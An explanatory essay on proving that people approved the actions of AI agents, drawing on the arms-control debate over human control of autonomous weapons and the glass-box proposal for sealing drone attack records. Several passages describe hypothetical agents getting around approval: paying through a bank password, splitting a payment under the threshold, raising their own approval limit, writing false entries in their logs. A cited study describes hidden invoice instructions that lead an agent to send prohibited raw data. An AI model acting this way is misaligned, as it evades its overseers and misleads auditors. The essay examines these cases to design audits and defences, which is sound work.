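# What the verification of human control over weapons teaches about auditing human approval of civilian AI agents

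## AI agents, human approval and the weapons debate

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, not only by producing text. Agents now send messages, move money and change software for people and companies, and the firms that build or run them often say that a person approves the important actions. An auditor, a customer or a court may want proof. Diplomats and arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for over a decade, because a state can say that an officer decided on an attack when a machine did. Many of them want what they call meaningful human control, which requires that a person with enough information and time actually decides on the use of force.

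### How an agent acts, and where a person can stop it

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model has no direct access to a bank account or a mailbox. Instead, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool (say, "bank transfer") and gives details such as the amount and the recipient. An ordinary program reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

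An approval step comes after an agent requests a tool and before the tool runs. Suppose Lena keeps the books of a small furniture maker and an agent handles the suppliers' invoices. The agent reads an invoice and requests a transfer of 4,800 euros to an account ending in 3071. Company policy treats any payment above 1,000 euros as a consequential action, meaning one that requires human approval under a stated policy because its effects are large or hard to undo. So the surrounding program holds the request, shows Lena the amount, the recipient and the invoice, and waits. If she clicks "approve", the program sends the transfer to the bank. If she refuses, the program gives the model the refusal as its next piece of text.

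The pause works only if the agent cannot make the payment any other way. If the agent also has the password to the bank's website, it can pay there without Lena ever seeing a request. Her confirmation, whether a click or a reply, is also weak evidence that she approved the payment, because the agent's own interface records it. A company that had quietly switched off the approval step could have the same program write the same line to the same file.

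Lena is "in the loop" because she must approve each payment before it goes out. She would be "on the loop" if payments went out automatically while she watched the list and could stop them. If she does nothing, a payment is blocked in the first arrangement but goes through in the second. An auditor who finds no interventions in an on-the-loop system's log therefore cannot tell from the log whether a careful supervisor had no objections or nobody was watching. Reviewing payments afterward is even less effective at stopping them. If Lena reads through the week's payments on Friday, she may spot a fraud and get the money back, but she cannot stop a transfer that went out on Tuesday.

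Having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee control either, because people who must approve many harmless actions stop looking closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. The labels also describe an arrangement that can change from one hour to the next. For this reason, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call "human-in-the-loop" a vague descriptor in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. Their example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It may require a human's authorization at one point in a mission and attack under AI control at another. Lena's company could make a similar change by raising its approval threshold from 1,000 euros to 100,000, and it could still truthfully say that it has an approval step.

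### Hashes, signatures and time stamps

Proposals for proving who approved what rely on a few ordinary cryptographic tools. The first is the hash, a short code that is computed from a record and changes if any part of the record changes.

A toy version fits on the back of an envelope. Write the digits of Lena's payment in a row, the amount and then the account: 4 8 0 0 3 0 7 1. Multiply each digit by its place in the row and add up the results:

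4×1 + 8×2 + 0×3 + 0×4 + 3×5 + 0×6 + 7×7 + 1×8 = 92

Lena writes 92 in her diary. A month later, somebody changes the amount in the stored record to 8400. An auditor repeats the sum and gets 88, which doesn't match the number in the diary, so the auditor knows that the record has changed.

The toy hash function is easy to cheat, because an amount of 6700 also gives 92. Real hash functions are designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second record with the same code. SHA-256, a common one, turns a record of any length into a code of 256 ones and zeros. But however good the function is, the forger could have changed both the payment and its code if Lena had kept them in the same file.

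A digital signature makes the diary unnecessary. It is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Lena's device computes the signature from the hash of the payment record and her secret key. If someone then alters the amount, the old signature no longer matches the record, and the forger cannot make a new one without the key. The auditor can tell from a valid signature that this exact record was signed with Lena's key, but has to find out some other way whether Lena was holding the key and whether she read what she signed.

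A time stamp shows that a record existed by a certain time. The clock on Lena's computer is poor evidence of this, since whoever runs the computer can set it. A stamp from a separate service is better. The service receives the record's hash, adds the current time and signs the two together, without seeing the record. An old document can get a fresh stamp, so the stamp doesn't show when the record was made, but for approvals the useful date is the latest one on which it could have been made. If the stamp on Lena's approval is earlier than the bank's record of the payment, nobody made up the approval after the payment.

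### Why weapons diplomacy met the problem first

Older arms-control agreements mostly limited objects, such as missiles and launchers, that inspectors could count or satellites could photograph. Human control of a drone can't be verified this way. The same airframe, with the same camera, radio link and warhead, can be flown by a remote operator or pick its own target, and the difference may lie entirely in the software. An overnight update could therefore make an inspector's findings obsolete. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe modern AI weapons as running along a continuum of modes, from remote control to full autonomy. Even after years of use on a closely watched battlefield, they say only that the Russian Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, "reportedly" includes autonomous targeting.

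*AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (Asser Institute, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years ago. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. He was describing what his side's weapon could do and had no evident reason to hide the machine's part in it. A government suspected of an unlawful strike, however, has good reason to say that an officer looked at the screen and decided, and its adversary has good reason to doubt that. Because of this mutual distrust, some researchers have proposed sealing a record of each remotely operated strike at the time, so that a state could later prove that a person was in control.

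Civilian firms could put the question off for longer. Before AI agents were in use, a bank transfer usually began with a person who wanted to make it, or with a fixed rule that a person had written.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and in 2023 they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. In practice, consensus means a single objecting state can block a text.

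The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December 2025, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use of lethal autonomous weapons within international law. Under the measures it lists, a responsible chain of command should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. States should also work against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Many of these measures resemble controls on civilian AI agents, such as spending limits and off switches.

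The draft leaves all checking to the state that owns the weapon, much as if a company promised to audit itself. Each state reviews the legality of its own weapons, and exchanging practices with others is voluntary. Each state must also have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of war. The draft provides for no outside verification, with no inspectors, no records that another state may see and no technical standard for what a record should contain.

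The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, which Aurel Sari quotes and analyses in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers any combination of weapons and technology that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair said before the adoption that the definition depends on capability, whatever the designers intended. On a literal reading, a drone with an autonomous mode falls under the definition even when a pilot is flying it by hand. Classifying weapons by capability is a sensible way to decide which ones need rules, but it cannot establish whether a person decided on a particular strike, which requires evidence from the strike itself.

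The chair made a second distinction, between specific targets and categories of targets. If personnel have picked out a specific group of targets, such as one particular enemy formation, that counts as their choice. If they have only named a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system counts as autonomous. The same distinction applies in Lena's case. "Pay this invoice" is a decision about a particular payment, while "pay any invoice from a known supplier" leaves the individual payments to the agent.

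The wording on human control shifted. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, asked that the word "human" go with both "judgment" and "control". Three days later, shortly before the report's adoption, Turkey's delegate spoke of the text's references to "control and human judgment", where "human" clearly modifies only "judgment". The delegate added that Turkey did not read these references as requiring constant direct human control, and that it did not read anything in the report as requiring states to share source code. Campaigners did not treat the phrase as a defeat, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the report as affirming that international law requires human control and judgment.

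According to the same article, the report lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which is the more important change for anyone interested in proof. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a system came to act as it did, was the closest thing in the drafts to a demand for evidence. There was pressure against outside scrutiny elsewhere too. On 3 September the chair told delegates that he had cut one of the later paragraphs to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A week after the adoption, Russia agreed that human control is important for complying with the law of war but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Seventh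 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A state that chose its own form of control and was also the only one to check it would almost always pass.

By the review conference in November, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. But Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the conference replaced it with "elaborate" early on 21 November, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The members will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the experts have two years and will report back in 2028, and that the decision leaves open whether the result will bind anyone. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

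Løvold concludes that states serious about the matter will have to pursue rules in another forum. He may be right about the law, but the choice of forum matters less for verification, because even a binding version of the December draft would have left each state to check its own compliance.

The best-known promise of human control made outside Geneva also lacks verification. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a notable joint statement from two rival nuclear powers, but it created no inspections or data exchange, and neither government offered the other a way to check whether it was keeping the promise.

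## What it means to prove that a human approved an action

A company that says a person approved a payment is making several claims at once, and good evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another. Take Lena's payment of 4,800 euros to the account ending in 3071. "A human approved it" breaks down into seven claims:

1. An identified person acted. Lena clicked, and not a program or a colleague at her desk.
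2. She had the authority to approve a payment of this size.
3. Her approval covered this payment, with this amount and this account.
4. She gave it before the money left.
5. The transfer that the bank carried out matched what she had approved.
6. No other payment above 1,000 euros escaped the process.
7. She understood the request and could have refused it.

An auditor can check most of these against the papers for a single payment. The claim that nothing escaped covers every payment in a period, so a flawless file on one payment doesn't prove it. Lena's understanding and her freedom to refuse are even harder to check, because they depend on her state of mind and her position in the firm, which a payment record doesn't capture.

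The usual proof is an authorization record, which is stored evidence that an identified person approved a specified action before it ran. Even a perfect record of a payment approval does not show whether the person had authority, whether she understood the request, whether the bank then did what she approved, or whether other payments were made without approval. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) similarly separates evidence of who or what an agent is, evidence that a request satisfies the policy, and evidence of what actually ran. It investigates a mathematical proof that a request satisfies the policy, which can keep private details hidden. Such a proof would not show that the agent then carried out that request and nothing else.

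### Four hard cases

Suppose Lena and the firm's owner, Marek, share a login to the payment system. The record of an approval then shows only that somebody with the password gave it. If only Marek may approve payments above 10,000 euros, an auditor can't establish from the record that a payment of 12,000 was approved by someone with the authority to do so. A digital signature doesn't help if they also share the key. If the agent uses the account too, the record may not even show that a person gave the approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) constructs a teaching case in which an unexplained email from a shared account could have come from the agent or from a person.

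A batch approval can also leave it unclear which actions the human approved. On Monday morning the agent presents forty invoices and Lena clicks "approve all". If the screen listed every amount and account, and the program stored that list with her approval, she approved each payment as precisely as she would have with forty separate clicks. But if she approved "this week's supplier invoices", she approved only a category, like a commander who names a type of target. The agent can then pay an invoice that arrives on Thursday, even though it didn't exist when she clicked. Even if the program stored the full list, Lena may well have only skimmed it.

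Now suppose Lena approves the transfer to 3071, and the agent then reads an email announcing new bank details and changes the account to 5526. Her approval is genuine, detailed and early, but the transfer doesn't match it. The auditor can detect this by comparing the approval with the bank's record. The agent's log may not show the change, because the agent could have written the approved number in it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval screen meant to prevent such mismatches. The screen takes the tool, the file and the recipient from a separate monitor, not from the agent's description, and the system checks again if any of them change after the review.

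If the agent instead swaps the account number before asking for approval, and the screen shows only "Pay timber invoice, 4,800 euros", the approved request and the transfer will match. The failure is then in what Lena understood, because she approved an account number she never saw.

In the last case the agent pays at 10:02 and Lena signs at 10:40. She might have approved the payment anyway, and Marek may be happy to treat it as authorized. But she had no real chance to refuse, because a refusal at 10:40 would not have stopped the payment. Similarly, an officer who signs for a strike after the missile has landed may accept responsibility for the strike without having decided on it.

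### Meaningful human control

The weapons debate began with whether the human's part amounts to a decision, because governments were already promising that a human would have some part. In March 2013 the British government told Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. But its 2011 military doctrine described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as legal if the system could properly assess the rules of war.

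*Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36, criticized this ambiguity. The group pointed out that a human would set some parameters of even a fully autonomous weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little. It called instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a target was suggested, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

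*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a think tank primer, gives an example of human control that isn't meaningful. A person sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. A log could identify her and show that she was authorized to press the button and did so before every shot, even though she knows nothing about what she is firing at or why.

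In the primer, Horowitz and Scharre also warn against asking for too much. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, had proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, but she still makes a real decision. Their own standard has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and proper design, testing and training give them effective control of the weapon. By this standard, Lena needs enough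 information from the order and the invoice to judge whether the firm owes the money, but she doesn't need to have seen the timber arrive.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for such control. It builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that process to include machines.

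One of them, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. This partly concerns what the system would do in other circumstances. If there were children at the target, it would have to detect them and behave accordingly. In one of their examples, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It was right on the usual photographs, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

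The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in that chain has meaningful control, because no one person understands both. The same can easily happen in an office. The engineers who built Lena's agent may know that text hidden in an invoice can mislead it, but assume that the customer will check. Lena may know that she answers for the payments, but assume that the agent checks the bank details.

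The two philosophers also meant their account for civilian machines, and they apply it to self-driving cars, where the relevant reasons include traffic rules rather than the law of war. Designers can also meet the tracking condition by simplifying the surroundings, for example by giving automated cars a lane away from cyclists. A bank account that holds only this month's supplier budget similarly simplifies the surroundings in which Lena's agent works. Drivers may need new kinds of training and licences to meet the tracing condition.

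Tracking is hard to audit because it concerns cases that did not happen. If Lena approved all 500 of last year's requests and all 500 were sound, the records can't show whether she would have refused a fraudulent one, so somebody has to test that. Control also doesn't guarantee a good decision. In another of the philosophers' examples, a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows can't comply with the law of war. She is in control, and therefore culpable. Likewise, all seven claims on the list can be true even if Lena knowingly pays a bribe.

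### Is the phrase too vague to enforce?

Critics have called "meaningful human control" vague almost since Article 36 coined the phrase. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed in 2014 that people had begun dropping the words "over individual attacks". That left it unclear whether they wanted control over weapon systems, over critical functions such as selecting a target, or over each attack. Horowitz and Scharre feared that without a clear definition the phrase would be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase".

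The legal scholar Masoud Zamani argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that the phrase has yet to produce a clear and enforceable standard. By 2024 states had given the UN Secretary-General a list of elements, many of which resemble the measures in the later Geneva draft. Zamani finds that the list leaves basic questions open. For instance, some munitions can't return once activated. He also asks whether the standard forbids software from taking over the work of the officers who plan an operation, or only requires an off switch. The United States holds that no single level of human judgment suits every context, and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

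Article 36 (2016) answered that these critics miss the point. It had always offered the phrase as an approach to the debate, not as its conclusion, and states still have to define the threshold that "meaningful" marks. They would have to do the same for other adjectives, such as "appropriate" or "sufficient".

Others have since done some of that work. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint project of a Swedish peace research institute and the Red Cross, sorts the practical measures into three groups. States can restrict the weapon itself (its types of target, its range, how long it operates), limit where it is used (for example, only in places without civilians), and set rules for how people supervise it and step in. The right combination depends on the circumstances. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*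 adds that states must specify who exercises judgment, when and where, across designers, commanders and operators. The operator at the end of the chain may have the least control of the three. The same could be true of Lena if somebody else decided what her approval screen shows.

The reply defends the phrase well as a tool for negotiators, but it concedes the critics' main point for an auditor, because nobody can check compliance with a threshold that is still to be defined. Adding "context" does not help by itself. According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, the British government later declared weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" unacceptable, and the Geneva draft of December 2025 uses a similar formula. Somebody still has to decide what is appropriate in a given context, and if the party under audit may do so after seeing the records, it will pass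 the audit.

### Auditable claims and three verdicts

Zhao and colleagues, writing about civilian agents, require this choice to come first. On their definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
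- the rule for reaching a verdict.

This definition is adapted from professional auditing, where an auditor asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. "Our agent is safe" and "our agent is under meaningful human control" both fail the definition, and an auditor can tell this without opening a log.

Marek's firm might tell its customers that "a person approves every large payment". The firm could make this claim auditable by stating that every transfer above 1,000 euros that the agent made from the company's main account between 1 and 31 March complied with version 3 of the payment policy. The policy requires a grant for each such transfer. A grant is a permission that records who approved what and is issued by a system the agent does not control. The bank records the transfers, and a separate approval service records the grants. An auditor would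 then judge the claim by the rule that Zhao and colleagues give for claims of this kind, which has three possible results.

The claim is contradicted if the records establish that one transfer broke the policy. Suppose the bank statement lists 26 transfers by the agent and the auditor finds grants for 25. The transfer without a grant contradicts the claim, provided that the approval service's record is complete for the relevant period. If the service lost a week of data in a server move, the missing grant may have existed, and the claim is undecidable. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the question. The claim is supported only if all 26 transfers have valid grants and there is evidence that the agent made no others. Zhao and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that one violation is enough to contradict the claim, while supporting it requires evidence that would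 have revealed any violation.

The "undecidable" verdict protects an honest firm with a broken server from a false accusation. It also gives a dishonest firm a reason to lose records, since "undecidable" looks better than "contradicted". Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate failing. A customer could go further and require in the contract that an undecidable claim count as a failed one.

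An auditable claim is usually narrower than the slogan it replaces. A reader of "a person approves every large payment" would not guess that the March claim excludes purchases on the company's credit card. The verdict also concerns only compliance with the stated policy, however lax. And according to Zhao and colleagues, even a complete set of records cannot establish what the approver understood. Six of the seven claims can be written in this format if the right records exist. For the seventh, a firm can at most write checkable requirements around the decision, such as what the screen must show.

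### One act, a batch or a whole mission

A policy must also specify how much a single approval may cover. The law of war uses the "attack" as its unit, requiring the people who plan or decide on one to verify the target, choose the means and call the attack off if circumstances demand it. The group Article 36 explains that one attack may consist of several strikes on several objects, but it must be bounded in space, time or concept. The group fears that autonomous weapons will widen these bounds. If a week-long hunt across a province counted as one attack, a commander could approve it on its expected overall outcome, even though some of its strikes would be unlawful on their own. Human Rights Watch (2016) likewise asked for control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

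Armed forces approve the use of force at several levels. When soldiers storm a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorized the mission, and each soldier decides in a fraction of a second whether to fire. Horowitz and Scharre call each of these decisions meaningful and don't settle which level of control a rule should require. They also count at least 30 countries with defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or planes too quickly for a person to approve each shot. People set the rules, switch the system on and watch it. Approving a whole mission is easier to defend for these systems because they act against a narrow class of threats and a person can switch them off.

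Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer duration reduce predictability and therefore control. The information behind the decision also goes out of date. Both points apply to standing permissions in an office. Approving "Pay these six suppliers up to 5,000 euros each until Friday" is much closer to deciding on particular payments than approving "pay our suppliers", which Lena might have done two years ago.

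Hossain and colleagues show why the smallest unit may not be the safest. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Nothing in this request looks wrong by itself, because the tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. The user agrees, and the agent sends the auditor the raw rows, which the user had prohibited.

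Their remedy is a monitor that tracks where each file came from. If the agent writes a file after reading the raw rows, the monitor treats the file as derived from them, whatever its name. It then classifies the proposed action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the history has gaps. The approval screen shows the user's original restriction beside a statement of what the action would do, given everything that came before, but it omits the classification. In tests the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when the researchers let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A study with 80 volunteers did not settle whether people approve fewer unsafe requests with this screen than with a plain chronological log of the same facts.

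Approving a limited batch is often the best compromise. Zhao and colleagues point out that asking a person to approve each action separately may encourage automation bias, while approval of a defined batch can still be checked. An exact list of forty payments is as easy to compare with a bank statement as forty separate approvals, and it interrupts Lena only once. Seeing the payments together also lets her notice that two of the invoices are for the same delivery.

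### Who decides which actions are consequential

Whatever the unit, people approve only the actions that somebody has classed as consequential. Article 36 interprets the law of war as requiring human judgment over every attack. In an office, the operator usually decides which actions need approval, and a poorly chosen rule leaves gaps. An agent could pay Lena's 4,800-euro invoice in five transfers of 960 euros, and none of them would reach the 1,000-euro threshold. If the firm lets the agent judge which actions are serious enough to ask about, the claim that no consequential action bypassed approval depends on the judgment of the agent being controlled.

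*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes how the operators of a scientific computing platform decided which agent actions need human approval. In the "approve" setting, an agent may read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before making changes anywhere else and before submitting any workflow (a series of computing jobs). The platform also has an "autopilot" setting without confirmations, but the operators have not moved any class of action to it.

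One of their reasons for guarding the other folders applies to almost any agent. Some of those files control the agent's own permissions, so an unapproved edit could change what needs approval later. Lena's firm should therefore treat changes to the payment threshold or the list of known suppliers as consequential actions, even though they move no money. Otherwise the agent could raise the threshold to 100,000 euros, make its payments and lower the threshold again. For the same reason, an auditable claim has to name the version of the policy. If it didn't, an auditor who read the policy in April would find the usual threshold of 1,000 euros.

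## The proposal for verifying human control of remotely operated weapons

An inspection of a drone's software has the same weakness as an April reading of Lena's payment policy, because it covers only the day of the visit. Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton University, and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed an alternative in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Each state would keep a sealed record of every attack so that it could show afterward that a person had ordered it, instead of trying to prove in advance that a drone can't attack on its own.

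### Why inspecting the software fails

A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Because the two had different warhead configurations, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and point out that AI systems offer nothing comparable to measure.

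With a drone, the inspectors would have to read the control program, which armed forces are unlikely to allow. Gubrud, in a 2014 post written with Altmann, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that even clear, well-documented code is hard to interpret. A state with something to hide could also obscure or encrypt it.

Full cooperation wouldn't solve the problem either. Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible* that a state could let inspectors read everything, pass the inspection, and then quickly upload a version that attacks autonomously. Some weapons might not even need new code. If a drone already finds, tracks and ranks targets and then waits for a person's approval, changing a setting may be enough to let it attack without that approval.

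A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be far easier to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and weapon mounts under the wings. Altmann would prefer such a ban, but he doesn't expect the around 40 countries that already own armed drones to give them up soon.

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed that a state show that, in each attack, an accountable person selected the target and gave the order. A plain ban on autonomous weapons would instead require the state to show that its drones lack the capability to attack autonomously, which is harder to verify because an order leaves traces and a missing capability does not. A supervisor who could have stopped the drone but did nothing would not meet the requirement. The main exception is for systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells faster than a person can react. A treaty could permit these under human supervision,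 but whenever there was time for a human decision, the system would have to wait for one until the last safe moment.

### What the console and the drone record

The operator sits at a console that may be thousands of kilometers from the drone. The console stores the video and other data on the operator's screen, the commands it receives, and video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also stores identity codes for the operator and the commander accountable for the attack, who may be the same person. Each carries a physical key that contains their code, and the weapon won't work without the keys.

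The record of an attack contains only the part of this data that starts just before the operator selects the target and, in Altmann's version, ends shortly after the order to fire. The state keeps the record, while a small device attached to the console computes the record's hash and stores it with the time of the order. The hash and the time stamp make up a "use of force identifier". Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", in contrast to a black box, because its hardware and software are open for anyone to study.

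A second glass box sits on the drone. It detects the launch of a missile or the firing of a gun, using its own sensor or a signal from the weapon, and records the time. It also stores a hash of the data the drone generated, while the data themselves go to the state. Right after the attack, the console sends its identifier over the radio link, and the drone's box stores a copy.

Here is how the records of one attack might look, with invented times. Sergeant Ruiz is flying the drone under Major Dahl's authority, and the target is a rocket launcher on a truck.

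| Time | At the console | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 14:06:40 | The slice begins, with the launcher on the screen | |
| 14:07:05 | Ruiz marks the launcher as the target | |
| 14:07:31 | Ruiz gives the order to fire, and the glass box notes the time | |
| 14:07:33 | | The missile leaves, and the glass box notes the time |
| 14:07:40 | The slice ends, and the glass box stores its hash with the stamp 14:07:31 | |
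| 14:07:41 | The console sends the identifier | The glass box stores a copy |

Ruiz's order came two seconds before the launch, so it could have caused it. If the drone's box had recorded a launch at 14:07:29, the order could not have been the cause. The copy of the identifier on the drone shows that the drone was in contact with this console at the time. Without that copy, investigators would ask who had been controlling the drone.

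The timestamps can reliably show that the order came before the launch only if the two clocks are synchronized. If the console's clock ran three seconds slow, an order that Ruiz gave at 14:07:34, a second after the missile had left, would be stamped 14:07:31 and appear to have come first. Gubrud and Altmann don't explain how to keep the clocks synchronized. Even if the order did come first, it may not have caused the launch, because a drone that was going to fire at 14:07:33 anyway would have produced the same two timestamps.

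In an office, the approval screen corresponds to the console and the bank corresponds to the drone. A receipt signed by the bank could serve the same purpose as the second glass box.

### Handing over the hash and keeping the record

The proposal relies on an international body set up by the treaty. Its inspectors would visit periodically, check that the glass boxes work and are properly installed, and download the identifiers. They would not see the recordings. A state might refuse to show anyone the video of Ruiz's attack during the war, because the video would reveal what the drone's camera can make out and how its crews operate. But the state can hand over the hash, since nobody can reconstruct the video from it.

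Suppose the inspectors collect the identifiers in March, and in November the other side alleges that the drone chose the truck by itself. The treaty body asks for the record of 14:07:31. The state hands over that slice of the recording, and the body computes its hash, which matches the identifier collected in March. The body now knows that the state has not edited the recording since March, and it can watch what Ruiz saw and did.

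In the 2013 paper, the treaty body would request records only when it had enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack. In Altmann's later version, it may also request records of attacks picked at random. He expects a delay of months, probably not much more than a year, so that the records' contents no longer matter to the fighting. Grounds for a challenge would include reactions that look too fast for a human and swarms that would need an implausible number of operators.

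Random selection makes the early handover much more valuable. In March the state doesn't know which attacks the body will ask about in November. To be safe, it would have to forge a convincing record of every autonomous attack before the handover, not just the one that ended up in the news.

Between inspections, verification depends on the boxes resisting tampering. If inspectors visit every three months, a state that can break into a glass box undetected has up to three months to invent a recording, compute its hash and store it with a false time. It would also have to alter the drone's box to match. Altmann describes an arrangement that could shorten this period, in which the control stations send their codes to a national server and the treaty body downloads them over a secure channel. If the treaty body downloaded them every night, the state would have less than a day.

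Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the treaty body's database would get only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but each identifier also contains a time stamp, so the thief would learn when each attack took place and, unless the body kept this information elsewhere, how many attacks each console had ordered. The leak might not matter much, because an enemy usually knows when it has been hit, but a general would probably still care about it.

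Nuclear experts had already considered sealing information first and disclosing it later. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a 2005 report from the US National Academies, which suggested that nuclear powers exchange hashed declarations of their full stockpiles and reveal them one part at a time. Each part that proved correct would increase confidence in the parts still sealed. Perry's own system gives every warhead a "passport", a chain of sealed entries that gains a new link whenever the warhead moves or changes status. Because the entries are chained, a state can't rewrite an old one without detection. The system combines an American hash function with a Russian one, so it stays secure as long as either function is secure, and neither side has to trust the other's. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute,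 showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

The passport also lets a state prove mathematically that it followed a rule such as "this warhead may move only between declared sites" without revealing where the warhead is, because a computer can check the rule. A sealed attack record doesn't allow this, because a computer has no comparable rule for checking whether Ruiz made a decision. Somebody has to watch the recording, so the state must eventually reveal it, at least to the inspectors.

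Short records need an extra precaution because, unlike a minute of video, they have few enough plausible versions that someone could guess them from their hashes. If a record contains only "Lena approved 4,800 euros to account 3071", an outsider could hash every plausible combination of amount and account and see which hash matches. The standard remedy is to add a long random number to the record before hashing it and to reveal the number only when the record is opened.

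### Where the scheme can fail

A false record can still have a valid hash. If a state fed the console a staged video, or had an actor press the buttons while the drone's computer chose the targets, the glass box would seal the false record. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claim only that the trail of evidence would be hard to forge. Major Dahl can also lend his key to somebody else, just as Lena can lend her signing key.

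Perry's system also depends on accurate source data, but a state has its own reasons to keep accurate warhead records. A government with a false inventory risks losing track of a warhead, and if it keeps a second, fake inventory, foreign satellites may expose the difference. The incentive is weaker for attack videos. Altmann says that armed forces routinely record remotely controlled attacks, but doctoring the archived videos would not stop an army from keeping track of its drones.

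The record may also be genuine and still show very little control. Gubrud and Altmann saw this problem in the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which lets a "semi-autonomous" weapon suggest targets but requires a human operator to select them. The directive defines selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. Gubrud and Altmann asked whether the operator has to move a cursor over the target or can "just say 'Go'" when the machine has found only one group of targets. An operator who said "go" to everything would still leave a complete set of valid identifiers.

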